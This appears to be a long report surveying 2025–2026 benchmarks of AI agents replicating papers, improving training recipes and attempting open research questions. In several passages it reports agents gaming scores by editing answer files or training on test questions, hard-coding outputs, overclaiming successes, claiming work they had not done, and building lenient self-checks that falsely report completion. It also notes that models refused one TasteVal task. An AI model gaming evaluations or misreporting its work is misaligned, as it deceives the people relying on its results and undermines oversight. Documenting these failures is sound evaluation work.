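*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) gave agents 20 prominent papers from the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and had them write all the code from scratch. The agents could browse the web but not open the papers' original code. The team copied each agent's finished work to a clean machine and ran it there, which made it easier to tell real results from numbers the agent had copied out of the paper.

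For each paper, the team and one of the original authors wrote a rubric that divides the work into smaller and smaller requirements. The rubrics contain 8,316 requirements in total, which cover the code, whether it ran, and whether the results match the paper's. A language model marks each of the smallest requirements as met or not met, and the score for each larger requirement is the weighted average of its parts' scores. Suppose a paper's main experiment has a weight of 3 and a follow-up has a weight of 1. An agent that scores 60% on the first and 20% on the second gets (3 × 60% + 1 × 20%) / 4 = 50% overall.

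In 2025 the best agent in the main test, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21.0%. Starace and colleagues also recruited eight people who had or were studying for a PhD in machine learning. On three of the papers, they scored 41.4% after 48 hours, against 26.6% for OpenAI's o1. The human score uses the best of three attempts at each paper, which inflates it somewhat. o1 led at first but barely improved after the first hour, while the people started slowly, kept improving and overtook it after about a day.

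Scores have since risen a long way, but on Code-Dev, an easier version of the test in which the judge reads the code and nobody runs it. In August 2026 Qwen, Alibaba's AI team, published Code-Dev scores of 93.0% for its own Qwen3.8-Max, 90.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 88.8% for Claude Fable 5. o1 scored 43.4% in 2025, with a different judge and scaffold.

The 93% on Code-Dev isn't comparable to the PhDs' 41.4%, because the PhDs' code had to run and produce the right results. Starace and colleagues found only a weak correlation (0.48) between o1's scores on Code-Dev and the full test. The line they fitted would convert 93% on Code-Dev to about 47% on the full test, but a line fitted to such an old model is a poor guide to current ones. The recent scores are good evidence that models can write code that looks like a correct implementation of a paper, but they don't show how often that code works.

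### Papers as their authors left them

In *RECLAIM*, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) took 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025, another leading machine-learning conference, and sorted them by what their authors had released, which determines how much help the agent gets. For each paper, they chose in advance one number that supports the central claim, such as 79.42% accuracy at classifying satellite images. The agent has to get close to that number by running the experiment itself, within a budget of time on GPUs, the chips that train AI models.

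Claude Sonnet 5 grades the attempts. It traces the reported number back to the run that produced it and gives no credit for a number copied from the paper. Human graders marked the same runs without seeing its verdicts, and the agreement was fairly good (0.82 on the F1 scale, where 1 is perfect). The strongest of the four models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, did much worse when it had to write the code:

| Tier | What the authors released | Share of papers checked at the conference | Reproduced by DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
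|---|---|---|---|
| Run | Code, data and the trained model | 33% | 14 of 34 (41%) |
| Retrain | Code and data | 44% | 9 of 33 (27%) |
| Reimplement | No code, though the data are public | 13% | 4 of 33 (12%) |

Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 did slightly better on the last tier, with 15%. Weighting DeepSeek's results by each tier's share of the conference gives an overall rate of about 30%. That is probably too high, because the team favoured papers with cheaper experiments.

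*RECLAIM* and CORE-Bench both supply working code, but *RECLAIM* requires more of the agent, which helps explain the gap between 41% and the near-perfect scores on CORE-Bench. On CORE-Bench, agents answer questions about the output of a program that the benchmark's makers have already run. In *RECLAIM*, the agent has to work out which experiment the number came from, set it up on unfamiliar hardware and get a result within a set tolerance. The models also differ. Salunkhe and colleagues left out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of the cost, and these would probably do much better. On ExpertCrowd-SWE, Claude Opus 5.5 scored about twice as high as a later version of DeepSeek's Flash model.

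No humans tried to replicate the same 100 papers. The nearest comparison that Salunkhe and colleagues cite is a long replication effort, described by Raff in 2019, that reproduced 162 of 255 papers (64%) without the authors' code. The papers and the standard of success were different, but the result suggests that a competent person wouldn't score 100% either.

### What the agent has to work out

Papers leave out much of what their authors did. Only 20 of the 100 papers in *RECLAIM* gave enough detail for the team to determine directly how much computing the chosen experiment needed. Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) argue in *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* that filling such gaps takes the same kind of exploration as open-ended research. Their suite, Replica, hides one results figure from a paper and gives the agent an hour and a seventh of a GPU to reproduce it. When the original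 experiment is too big for those limits, the agent has to design a smaller one that still tests the claim, which takes some real experimental design, though a modest amount. PaperBench requires less of this because the original authors supplied clarifications wherever a paper was unclear.

Falck and colleagues trained a small model, Faraday, to make these decisions and leave the coding to GPT-5.5. On papers from fields it had not trained on, Faraday scored an average of 8% higher than GPT-5.5 working alone and 6% higher than Claude Opus 4.8. The larger models were more likely than Faraday to hard-code outputs or take shortcuts that made their results look better. Since GPT-5.5 wrote the code both with Faraday and alone, the gain suggests that deciding what to run is a separate skill from programming. But GPT-5.5 also judged the work in both training and testing, so Faraday may have partly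 learned what GPT-5.5 rewards. Human experts also preferred Faraday's work, at least in cases where GPT-5.5 had preferred it.

Agents are good at the debugging that replication requires. In one CORE-Bench task, a program crashed because the path to its working folder exceeded a 108-byte limit in the operating system. Several agents found the cause and changed a single setting. With a different scaffold, GPT-5.4 found the data folder empty, searched the web for the paper's results and submitted a number from the wrong experiment. Nadgir and colleagues found that agents succeeded 95% of the time when they repaired the original code and 68% when they gave up on it and wrote their own. The gap was about the same on tasks where some attempts repaired the code and others replaced it, so it probably isn't just the result of agents rewriting code on harder tasks.

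The agents are worse at using a large compute budget. Failed attempts in *RECLAIM* used an average of 29% of their GPU time. On the 12 most compute-intensive papers, the four agents used 6% of their GPU time and reproduced one result in 48 attempts. A larger budget wouldn't have helped, because they stopped long before using up the one they had. Salunkhe and colleagues suspect that compute-intensive experiments are also more complicated, which is plausible because these experiments more often involve training a model from scratch.

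In 63 of the 400 runs, the agent rebuilt the method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers, even though this comparison should make a wrong result easy to recognise. Agents that successfully rebuilt a method usually tested one component against a published figure before using much GPU time. Agents also misjudged their own work, claiming 128 successes when the grader confirmed 73. MiniMax-M2.7 claimed 43 and had 10, while DeepSeek claimed 19 and had 27. On CORE-Bench, agents reported an average confidence of 32% but were right 93% of the time, and they were no more confident about their correct answers than their wrong ones.

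One of Owen's interviewees worried that an agent might report that a method had failed when the agent itself was at fault. A researcher can catch this mistake in a replication by comparing the result with the published number, but a new experiment has no published number to compare against.

### A question with a known answer

In a replication suite, the original researchers have already chosen the question, and the benchmark's makers have chosen which result the agent must reproduce. The paper also leaves out most of the ideas that the researchers tried and dropped. As with a mined issue, the agent can assume that a solution exists, so if its first version doesn't work, it can blame its own mistake and keep looking.

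Replicating a paper involves less uncertainty than research does, but some remains because some published claims are false. Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026*, a guide for coding agents, describes a public challenge to reproduce the major claims of every paper at that year's conference. Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* reports that 1,221 people and their agents examined 2,226 papers in 19 days. Automated judges counted 266 as fully reproduced and found at least one false or contested claim in 23% of the papers.

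Some of the reported errors were real. One paper had a flawed theorem, and another paper's code trained the model towards a different goal from the one in its text. Several authors confirmed the findings and began corrections. But teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers, and reviewers overturned some of the supposed refutations. Finding an error that nobody knew about is closer to research than matching a known number, but the agents still needed people to check the errors they reported.

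That checking is harder when agents do their own research. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026) surveyed 24 systems that automate some part of research. Of these, 83% had released their code, but only 38% had released the random seeds or records that an outsider would need to reproduce a run.

Replication also rewards the agent for adding as little as possible. A paper may contain a new derivation, but the agent is given it in the text and has to implement it faithfully. Someone replicating Strassen's work would start with his seven multiplications. The remaining gaps, such as a missing setting or an unstated way of preparing the data, usually have conventional answers, so the agent can fill them well by interpolation.

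Replicating published research may also test recall. Nearly all the papers in PaperBench have public code, and Starace and colleagues warned in 2025 that later models might have learned it in training. The models that now score around 90% on Code-Dev came out after that warning. *RECLAIM* uses newer papers, but all four models it tested came out after those papers. Its Reimplement tier protects best against recall because there is no official code to memorise, which may partly explain the low scores there.

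A better check would be to change a detail of the method so that memorized code gives the wrong number. The benchmark's makers would then have to run the altered experiment themselves to get the correct number. This would be expensive, but it would stop agents from aiming at a published figure.

Even if models rely partly on recall, replication is better evidence about implementation than issue-fixing. Replication suites test the coding and debugging that take up much of a researcher's day, from installing the software to producing a number. The evidence is strongest where the code already exists, as in the trial that halved people's working time. But nobody has written the code for a new idea yet, so the Reimplement tier is the closest match to that work. The best rate on that tier is 15%, from models well behind the frontier. Testing the leading models on the full version of PaperBench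 would be a good way to find out how much better they are.

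## Can agents improve AI systems, and are their methods new?

An agent replicating a paper has finished when its result matches the published one. Other benchmarks give the agent a working AI system and a budget, and it has to raise the system's score as far as it can. Nobody knows the best possible score, so an agent could in principle do better than any person has. AI companies want this kind of work from automated research, since a method that trains an equally good model with less computing saves them a lot of money. But the score doesn't show whether the agent raised it by tuning settings, combining published methods or inventing something.

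METR's RE-Bench (2024) became a model for later tests. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes it as seven research-engineering problems on which agents and human experts compete under time limits. The agents of the time did better than the experts when both had a few hours, but worse when both had longer. The agents found the easy improvements quickly and then stopped making progress.

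*DeltaML-Bench* (Moukpe, Aryal and Kenney, 2026) notes that some agents on RE-Bench also cheated, for example by changing the files that held the correct answers. Agents cheated on the paper's own benchmark too, where they have to beat the published result of one of 48 papers. With a simple scaffold, up to 47.9% of runs gamed the score. With a scaffold that explored many solutions in parallel, no cheating was detected, and GPT-5's success rate rose from 9.4% to 33.9%. These models are old now, but the results suggest that a higher score needs to be checked for cheating and can reflect the scaffold as much as the model.

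### Turning a base model into an assistant

Post-training is the further training that turns a base model, which only continues text, into an assistant. In *PostTrainBench* (2026), an agent has ten hours on one Nvidia H100 GPU to raise a small base model's score on a given test. It has to find training data and choose a method. In March 2026 the best agent averaged 23.2%, while the assistants that the base models' developers had released averaged 51.1%.

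Agents have since closed much of that gap. *TrainExplorer* (2026) includes November results for one of the base models, Alibaba's Qwen3-4B, which scores 4.5% untrained and 44.8% in Alibaba's official version. GPT-5.6 Sol raised the base model's score to 36.5%, Claude Opus 4.8 to 30.8% and GPT-5.5 to 27.5%. The March averages cover several base models, so the two sets of results aren't directly comparable, but the best agent has gone from less than half of the official score to about four-fifths of it.

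The results varied widely between tests. GPT-5.6 Sol's version scored 93.5% on a test of whether a model can call software tools correctly, compared with 84.0% for the official model. On ArenaHard, a test of open-ended requests, GPT-5.6 Sol's version scored 13.6% and the official model scored 49.2%. Beating the official model on a narrow skill is less impressive than it looks, because an agent trains for one test at a time, while Alibaba needed a single model that performed well across many tasks.

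None of this requires a new method, because companies and academics have published many recipes for post-training small models. The agent has to pick one, find suitable data and get it working in ten hours. Some agents took shortcuts, such as training on the test questions or downloading the finished assistant instead of making their own. Future scores may also rise because developers train models on similar tasks. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes a way to produce post-training tasks in bulk for this purpose.

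### The NanoGPT contest

The NanoGPT speedrun is harder to improve because people have competed on it publicly since May 2024. Contestants train a small language model with 124 million parameters on eight H100s, trying to reach a loss of 3.28 as fast as possible. Loss measures how badly the model predicts text. The record time fell from 45 minutes to under two minutes in the first two years.

The contest's history shows what people did on a task of this kind. A METR researcher, with help from Claude Code, sorted the first 77 records by where each idea came from. Ideas imported directly from papers or software libraries made training 6.7 times faster, adapted ideas 3.0 times and ideas invented for the contest 1.6 times. (These factors multiply to give the whole speed-up of about 31 times.) Most of the progress was therefore interpolation. But a third of the records after the first 20 used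 an invented idea, and developers have since used one early invention, a procedure for adjusting a model's weights called Muon, to train large commercial models such as Kimi K2.

By April 2026, four records credited an AI agent alongside a person. All four were real improvements, and one agent found a setting that the code had ignored for months. None involved a deep idea, but a random sample of recent human records looks much the same, so four records are too few to show a difference between the two groups.

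METR then compared how much improvement agents and people could each produce for the same money. People need about 16 hours of work to make training 1% faster, which costs roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. Suppose an agent makes training 1.5% faster and then finds no further improvements. The same gain from people would cost $3,750, so the agent is cheaper if it has spent only $2,000, but more expensive once it spends over $3,750. The budget at which both produce the same improvement, here $3,750, is the agent's *expenditure horizon*.

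METR started six models from the 78th record, with up to $10,000 each for computing and for running the model. Opus 4.8 had a horizon of about $3,300 and a final speed-up of roughly 1.5%, while GPT-5.5 had a horizon of about $2,300 and a speed-up of roughly 1%. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 had horizons of zero because their apparent gains vanished when METR reran the code. People have put perhaps $250,000 worth of labour into the contest, so the agents' contributions were small by comparison.

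The horizons depend heavily on the assumed price of human work, which comes from interviews with two contestants and a language model's guesses about the rest. If people could deliver a 1% improvement for $1,000, Opus 4.8's horizon would be $120, and if they needed $10,000, it would be $14,400. The list of changes is more informative. The contest's maintainer would have accepted about 70% of them but thought they were mostly adjustments to settings, of little use for training other models. The maintainer admired one exception, GPT-5.5's rewrite of the code that loads the training data.

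Here too, agents can speed up training by recalling known improvements instead of finding new ones. When METR started agents from a much older record, the agents reintroduced improvements that people had made later, and Opus 4.7 wrote that it was applying known ones. The later starting point avoids this problem because no model knew of any record after the 78th.

### Ten thousand runs and no new method

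In a second track of the contest, entrants can change only the optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the weights) and a few related settings, and results are measured in training steps instead of minutes. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), Claude Code with Opus 4.7 and Codex with GPT-5.5 worked on this track for two weeks in the spring. They made about 10,000 training runs, and Opus set a record of 2,930 steps, while the best human result was 2,990.

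The agents could read the other contestants' entries, and they won largely by combining them. Opus's record relied on a variant of Muon that it had found in a contestant's public code. Prime Intellect also tried one round in which every idea had to pass a novelty check before the agents could test it. The agents produced plenty of ideas, but none improved on the baseline.

In Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, published in August, agents tried to reduce the steps a recipe needed. They had no internet access and were told only that a better method existed. The company did 153 runs across 18 models, with eight H200 GPUs per run. The starting recipe needed 3,290 steps, and the best human claim was 2,600. Claude Fable 5 reached 2,726 in nearly nine days, closing 82% of the gap. Opus 5 closed 54%, and GPT-5.5 only 8%.

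These are each model's best runs, which depend partly on luck. Two runs of the same model typically ended 54 steps apart after a day. But Fable 5 finished almost 200 steps ahead of Opus 5, so luck can't explain its whole lead.

Almost every model found the same winning ideas, and Prime Intellect attributes the differences in their results to how they ran experiments. Weaker models dropped an idea after one failed run, sometimes when their own bug had caused the failure. Stronger models repeated borderline results, went back to rejected ideas when the recipe changed, and removed parts that no longer helped. Fable 5 also tested pairs of changes that each made things worse alone but helped together. Running experiments well is part of research taste, and it made a large difference even though no model produced a fundamentally new method. The company was surprised at how few new ideas appeared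 and couldn't tell whether the contest or the models were responsible.

### Separating taste from coding

The speedrun tests the choice of experiments and the ability to code them together. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) separates the two. The model under test acts as the Researcher, which decides what to try and interprets the results but may not write any experiment code. A second agent, the Coder, runs each experiment and reports the numbers. The Coder is always Claude Opus 4.8, so differences in score should come from the Researcher.

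The team wrote the eight tasks from scratch and has not published them. They include choosing data for training a language model, adjusting trained models and predicting human preferences. The paper describes one task that the team left out of the benchmark, in which the Researcher gets about 5 billion tokens of unfiltered web text in nine languages and picks 500 million of them to train a small model. The score is the model's average loss across the languages, weighted equally, although the pool has 1.47 billion tokens of Chinese and only 12 million of Zulu. The Researcher has to decide, for example, how often to repeat the Zulu pages and whether removing menus and cookie notices helps.

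Each attempt gets 40 hours of computing on one H100 and must finish within 120 hours. The Researcher proposes an experiment in words, and one monitoring model rejects the proposal if it is so vague that the Coder would have to make research decisions. Another monitor checks that the Coder's report contains no advice. The Researcher sees how each solution scores on a validation set and can use the scores to plan the next experiment. The final score comes from a separate test set that the Researcher never sees.

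The team recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. At least two attempted each task, with the same Coder and budget as the models but no AI help in planning or interpreting experiments. The team also paid them to spend 4 to 16 hours reading up on the field beforehand. The best human attempt on each task became the expert baseline.

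### The compute multiplier

The main measure is the *compute multiplier*, the experimental compute an expert needs to reach a score, divided by what the model needs to reach it. The two attempts rarely end level, so Jaffe and Sherburn compare them at the lower of the two final scores. If *H*(*s*) is the number of GPU-hours after which an attempt reached that score *s*, then

compute multiplier = *H*<sub>expert</sub>(*s*) / *H*<sub>model</sub>(*s*),

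and the weaker attempt always counts as having used its full 40 hours. Suppose the expert finishes with a lower loss than anyone expected, after 40 hours, and the model gets there in 20. The multiplier is 40/20 = 2. If the model is the weaker one, and the expert passed its final score after only 10 hours, the multiplier is 10/40 = 0.25.

Each model attempted each task six times. The team took the geometric mean over attempts, then over tasks, so a multiplier of 2 on one task and 0.5 on another average out to 1. For models far from expert level, they made the comparison through intermediate models. The second measure, in the last column below, does not account for time and uses a scale where a deliberately weak solution scores 0 and the expert's final solution scores 1.

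| Researcher | Compute multiplier (95% interval) | Final score (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15–4.37) | 1.14 (1.01–1.31) |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 (0.75–3.70) | 1.09 (0.91–1.29) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 (0.77–3.02) | 1.13 (0.94–1.32) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.29 (0.69–2.33) | 1.11 (0.91–1.35) |
| Best expert on each task | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.59 (0.31–1.09) | 0.92 (0.71–1.15) |
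| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 (0.16–0.54) | 0.70 (0.39–0.98) |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 (0.06–0.21) | 0.53 (0.22–0.73) |
| GPT-4 | 0.03 (0.01–0.08) | 0.22 (0.06–0.55) |

Opus 5.5 is the only model in its standard setup whose interval lies wholly above 1. Its average attempt beat the best of two or more specialists, at an average cost of $282 against $9,123 for an expert's attempt. The interval is wide because results vary enormously between tasks and there are only eight. (Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 refused to do one of them, but leaving it out for everyone hardly changes their scores.)

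The split between Researcher and Coder doesn't seem to have distorted the results. Opus 4.8's multiplier was 0.80 when it did both jobs and 0.84 with a separate Coder. The experts may have found the arrangement less natural, since the monitor rejected on average between five and six of their proposals per attempt, usually for vagueness, and fewer than one for the leading models. But rejections used no GPU time and became much rarer as the experts got used to the system.

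The starting point also matters when interpreting a multiplier of 2.3. In TasteVal, everyone starts from a weak solution to a problem that nobody has worked on, while the agents in METR's NanoGPT test started from code that dozens of people had been improving for two years, and soon ran out of things to try. Jaffe and Sherburn plotted scores against cost for four of their tasks. Opus 5.5 beat the experts at every budget they observed, so it has no expenditure horizon on those tasks. The two tests also used different models, but agents have been good at making early, easy gains since RE-Bench, and TasteVal has more of those gains available.

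### Why the two trends differ

The best models' compute multiplier has doubled about every 3.0 months since December 2025 (95% interval 1.7 to 5.0), compared with every 14.0 months before then. The final score has doubled every 14.6 months since 2023, with no statistically significant change of pace.

The difference may come from how the two measures work, though Jaffe and Sherburn don't explain it. Progress on a task usually slows as the easy improvements run out. Suppose an expert reaches 0.8 after 10 hours, 0.9 after 20 and 1.0 after 40. A model that ends at 0.8 has a multiplier of 10/40, or 0.25. If its successor ends at 0.9, the multiplier is 0.5, and if the next model ends at 1.0, the multiplier is 1. Across the three models, the final score rises by a quarter while the multiplier quadruples.

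The real results follow this pattern. From GPT-5.2 to Opus 5.5, the final score rose by a factor of 1.6, from 0.70 to 1.14, while the multiplier rose by a factor of about eight. Score gains raised the multiplier less for models far below expert level, because an expert passes through the low scores in the first few hours, when progress is fast. Some of the acceleration since December may therefore come from models reaching the flat part of the expert's curve, and some from a real change in how fast they are improving, but the experiment can't separate the two.

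Both measures are valid. If a shortage of GPUs limits an AI company, halving the time an experiment series takes is very valuable even when the end result is only slightly better. But when the multiplier doubles every three months, the results don't necessarily get twice as good. The multiplier also applies to one GPU running one experiment at a time. A company with ten thousand GPUs can run many experiments side by side, so its gain from a Researcher that needs fewer rounds may be larger or smaller.

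Some of the models' habits have improved in ways only weakly reflected in the final score. In the last quarter of the budget, 21% of GPT-5's attempts improved, compared with 43% of Fable 5.1's. More thinking also seems to help. When the team made Opus 5 keep reasoning between experiments, it began to write down numerical predictions and the conditions under which it would abandon a run. Its measured efficiency rose by 38%, although the margin of error includes no change. The experts were still better at judging whether a gain was real. The strongest first measured how much results varied between identical runs and then ignored any gain smaller than that, while Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

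### Taking the scoring rule away

Researchers often lack a clear score. For example, a team that wants to make a model more helpful first has to decide how to measure helpfulness, and the measure may be misleading. Jaffe and Sherburn tested how much their models depended on the score by rewriting four of the tasks. They told the Researcher that a hidden score existed but not how it worked, and they gave it no validation set and no feedback on its solutions.

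Without the scoring rule, Opus 5's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54 and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057, so each model lost roughly half of its efficiency or a little more. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. For Opus 5, the plausible loss ranges from four-fifths of its multiplier to nothing.

The experts could see their scores while doing these tasks, so comparing them with models that could not is unfair to the models. People would presumably also do worse without the score, and the real gap between experts and models may not have widened at all. In almost every attempt, the models built a test of their own. Opus 5 often looked for public data that resembled what it thought the hidden set would contain, while Opus 4.5 usually set aside part of its training data, which often predicted the real score badly. Designing a measure is a stage of research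 that the ordinary version of TasteVal does for the Researcher, and the newer model appears to be better at it, though the evidence is slim.

Both versions also give agents the problem to solve. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compares models' research proposals with papers that people later published, and reports that the proposals were much closer to the papers in broad direction than in concrete approach.

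### Five hundred and forty submissions, none invented

Jaffe and Sherburn sorted the final solutions into four classes to find out what kind of ideas had produced these scores. They classified 540 solutions from 18 models, 30 from each, and all of the human experts' solutions.

| Class | What the solution does | Share of experts' solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned | Follows an existing recipe and adjusts its settings | 20% |
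| Composed | Combines published parts in a new way, using each essentially as published | 72% |
| Modified | Changes the structure of at least one borrowed part | 8% |
| Invented | Has at least one structural part that is not in the literature | 0% |

Invention in this sense is close to new derivation, and the other three classes are interpolation. None of the 540 model solutions counted as invented, and neither did any of about 1,600 further experiments from the most successful attempts, including ideas that had failed. The models have moved up the scale, however. Most solutions from attempts with a multiplier below 0.5 were tuned, while most from attempts above 0.5 were composed. Modified solutions were very rare in models before GPT-5.6 Sol.

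Neither the models nor the experts, whom leading laboratories had hired to do research, produced an inventive solution, so the result can't show that the models lack an ability to invent that the experts have. The human sample was also small, at about two dozen attempts. If one expert solution in ten were inventive, a sample of 24 would still contain none about 8% of the time.

Agents may well rely on known methods because the tasks do little to reward new ones. A researcher with 40 GPU-hours and a score to raise has little reason to try an untested idea when a known one will probably help. In the NanoGPT contest, people spent about eight times as many hours per percentage point of improvement on methods they invented as on methods they imported, even though most of the methods available to import had already been used. *FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result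 on 18 tasks that involved improving a standard machine-learning method. An agent that kept any change that raised the score did as well as the best of five more elaborate agents, and agents that tried a wider variety of solutions did no better.

The classifier may also be too strict. It was a model, Claude Fable 5, that could take up to 100 web-search steps per solution, and Jaffe and Sherburn don't report checking its labels against human ones. Muon is the clearest invention to come out of the speedrun, but a strict judge could easily have labeled it "modified" because it depends on a decades-old method for processing matrices. METR's researcher used a looser rule, counting an idea as invented if its core originated in the contest.

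There are other reasons to be careful about using a model as the judge. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two proposals for AI safety research was better. Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing and an estimated 77% for other researchers. Recognising novelty is a different and perhaps easier task, since it partly involves looking things up. Still, a simple check would be to test the classifier on known inventions, with its search limited to what was public before each one appeared. If it missed most of them, the zero would be very weak evidence.

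The NanoGPT evidence suggests more strongly than TasteVal does that the lack of new methods is due to the models themselves. People have repeatedly invented new optimizers for the NanoGPT contest, so the task leaves room for new methods. When Prime Intellect required novelty, its agents couldn't improve on the baseline, and when it gave newer models up to nine days, they still found variations on existing methods. The limited budget of a single attempt is therefore a less likely explanation here than in TasteVal.

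Even so, the contest is not an equal comparison. Its inventions came from dozens of people over more than a year, and the record leaves out their failed attempts, which took up most of their time. The round that demanded novelty used Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, which did far worse than Fable 5 and Opus 5 on TasteVal's or Prime Intellect's later tests. Systems built on language models have also produced new results elsewhere. Kirgis and colleagues list AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that repeatedly mutates and tests model-written programs and has improved on known algorithms in mathematics and computing.

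TasteVal's zero is probably due mostly to tasks that reward composition, and partly to a strict classifier. The speedrun results are better evidence that the models of mid-2026 seldom produced new training methods on their own, even with time and a reason to try. For many purposes, this matters less than it sounds. The experts' own solutions were 92% tuned or composed, and a Researcher that composes published methods twice as fast as a specialist, for a thirtieth of the price, would speed up a good part of ordinary AI research. But if progress comes to depend on new methods like Muon, we can't tell much from these scores about how soon a model might find one.

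A more decisive test would give agents and people a problem whose best solution is an invention that its discoverers haven't yet published.

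## Can agents answer open research questions?

Kirgis and colleagues ran a test of roughly this kind in the summer of 2026. They had AI agents try to answer the main questions of two papers that were under review at NeurIPS but not yet public. The papers' authors then graded the agents' work as if it were a conference submission. The team calls this a *shadow evaluation*. The agents couldn't have memorised the findings or looked them up, and the graders had already spent months on the same questions.

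One question was whether researchers can control a language model's personality by changing its weights, treating traits such as cheerfulness as directions they can measure and combine. The other was about TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data. The agent had to build a method to detect, without seeing the correct answers, when TabPFN's accuracy drops on new data, and the method had to use a property specific to this kind of model.

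Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 in model credits, extra GPU credits and full access to the web. It could send its drafts to several AI reviewers. People stepped in to fix a software bug, extend the deadline by a day and ask for a more readable final draft.

### Working code, rejected papers

The agents handled the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. When four rented GPU machines kept crashing, the agent traced the fault to a missing system folder and fixed it. Most of the collaborators the team surveyed beforehand had expected an agent to get stuck on errors like this.

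The graders rejected both papers. They gave the personality paper 2 out of 6 and the TabPFN paper 1, the lowest possible score. A lack of ideas wasn't the main complaint. The personality paper's best mark was 3 out of 4 for originality, and both graders found that the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own early ones. They objected mostly to what the agents did next. From the logs, Kirgis and colleagues identified five failure modes:

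- *Poor judgement about what makes research publishable.* The personality agent picked its five main traits by hand and measured them mainly by counting words from a fixed list for each trait. A model trained on cheerful text will use more cheerful words, so the count may show little more than that the training took place.
- *Uncreative responses to criticism.* The TabPFN agent tried a handful of signals from inside the model, found that none beat simpler methods, and concluded that no such signal could. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called this "a huge leap", and the agent's own AI reviewer made the same objection. Over ten rounds of revision, the agent mostly answered criticism with caveats and narrower claims.
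- *Failure to backtrack.* The same agent ruled out all six of its approaches within 14 hours. It had more than 100 hours left, but it spent them defending the negative result instead of starting again.
- *Poor awareness of resources.* The personality agent planned 42 hours of exploration and stopped after five. Both agents finished with more than half of their model credits unspent.
- *Drifting from instructions.* Both papers ran onto a tenth page despite a nine-page limit, which would have been enough for NeurIPS to reject them without review.

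These categories overlap. The first four could all come from settling on one approach too early, and the study's coauthors disagree about whether the underlying problem is a lack of creativity, poor judgement or an inability to abandon an idea.

### A second model and several doubts

The team repeated the TabPFN task with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex. This agent found a real dataset that had shifted, whereas Opus 4.8 had mostly created shifts artificially. But its experiments were also too small, and it contributed nothing new. It made the opposite budgeting mistake, spending all $3,000 in just over two days and leaving nearly 100 hours unused. So the failures occur with more than one model and scaffold.

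Two papers are far too few to estimate how often agents fail. The graders also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had their own preferred methods. The notes on the personality paper include a side comment that it misses the point of the grader's own paper. The graders coauthored the shadow evaluation, and some of its core team are known for arguing that runaway self-improvement is unlikely to be imminent. Bias could have lowered a score by a point, but it is unlikely to have turned a good paper into a 1 or a 2. The graders' reviews list specific flaws, and the team published the reviews so other experts can dispute them.

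A bigger limitation is that no person did the same task. The original research took months and used far more GPU time, and a capable researcher who was new to the question might also fail to write an acceptable paper in six days. Lack of time probably doesn't explain the agents' failures, since they left hours and credits unused. But the study judged them by the standard of a leading conference, so it doesn't show how they compare with a person working for a week.

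Models have also improved since the study. Opus 5.5 has nearly three times the compute multiplier of Opus 4.8 on TasteVal. Kirgis and colleagues planned a follow-up with more papers and with GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 5 and Fable 5. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), who helped lead the study, also promised in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* to run shadow evaluations regularly. No follow-up seems to have appeared by early December 2026.

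### Newer models on fifteen open problems

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on a larger set of questions, mostly outside AI research. Ten scientists, most of them linked to US national laboratories, proposed 15 unpublished ideas for following up their own papers in fields such as plasma physics and quantum computing. They also listed the conditions that a successful follow-up would have to meet, and the agents could read them. Nine agents each wrote a paper on every idea, with no time limit. None of the 135 papers met all the conditions.

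Strict marking explains part of that zero. A paper had to satisfy every item on the list, and 128 of the 135 lacked an adequate version of some required file or record, such as a dated plan written before the experiments. If a paper had needed to satisfy only 90% of the scientific conditions, GPT-6 Astra would have passed on four of the 15 ideas and Opus 5.5 on three. (GPT-6 Astra was also the judge, which may have helped it.)

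The results of the integrity check are harder to dismiss. In total, 114 papers failed, most often because the paper didn't match the code, and in 68 papers the agent claimed work it hadn't done. All 15 of Opus 4.8's papers failed, compared with 11 of Opus 5.5's and four of GPT-6 Astra's. But Kirgis and colleagues found no misrepresented results in Opus 4.8's two final papers. That may be because they told the main agent to double-check its helpers' work. Lee and colleagues also counted mismatches that could be honest mistakes.

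The team read 64 of the runs closely and found familiar weaknesses. In 34 of them, the agent noticed that it had missed a requirement but wrote up the shortfall instead of trying something else. In 58, the agent checked its own work too leniently. Claude Fable 5, for example, left four of its planned experiments out of its schedule. It then built a checker from the same schedule, and the checker reported that all 41 runs were complete.

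### Proposing experiments and choosing between them

The graders in the shadow evaluation preferred the agents' first ideas to what the agents did with them. Kanke (2026) looked more closely at that early stage in *rTaste*. Six models read seven recent papers on language processing, with each model working once as a single researcher and once as a team. For every paper, they proposed five small experiments, ranked them, and predicted whether each result would pass a threshold they had set. A separate agent then ran every experiment, including the ones ranked last, and other models judged the results.

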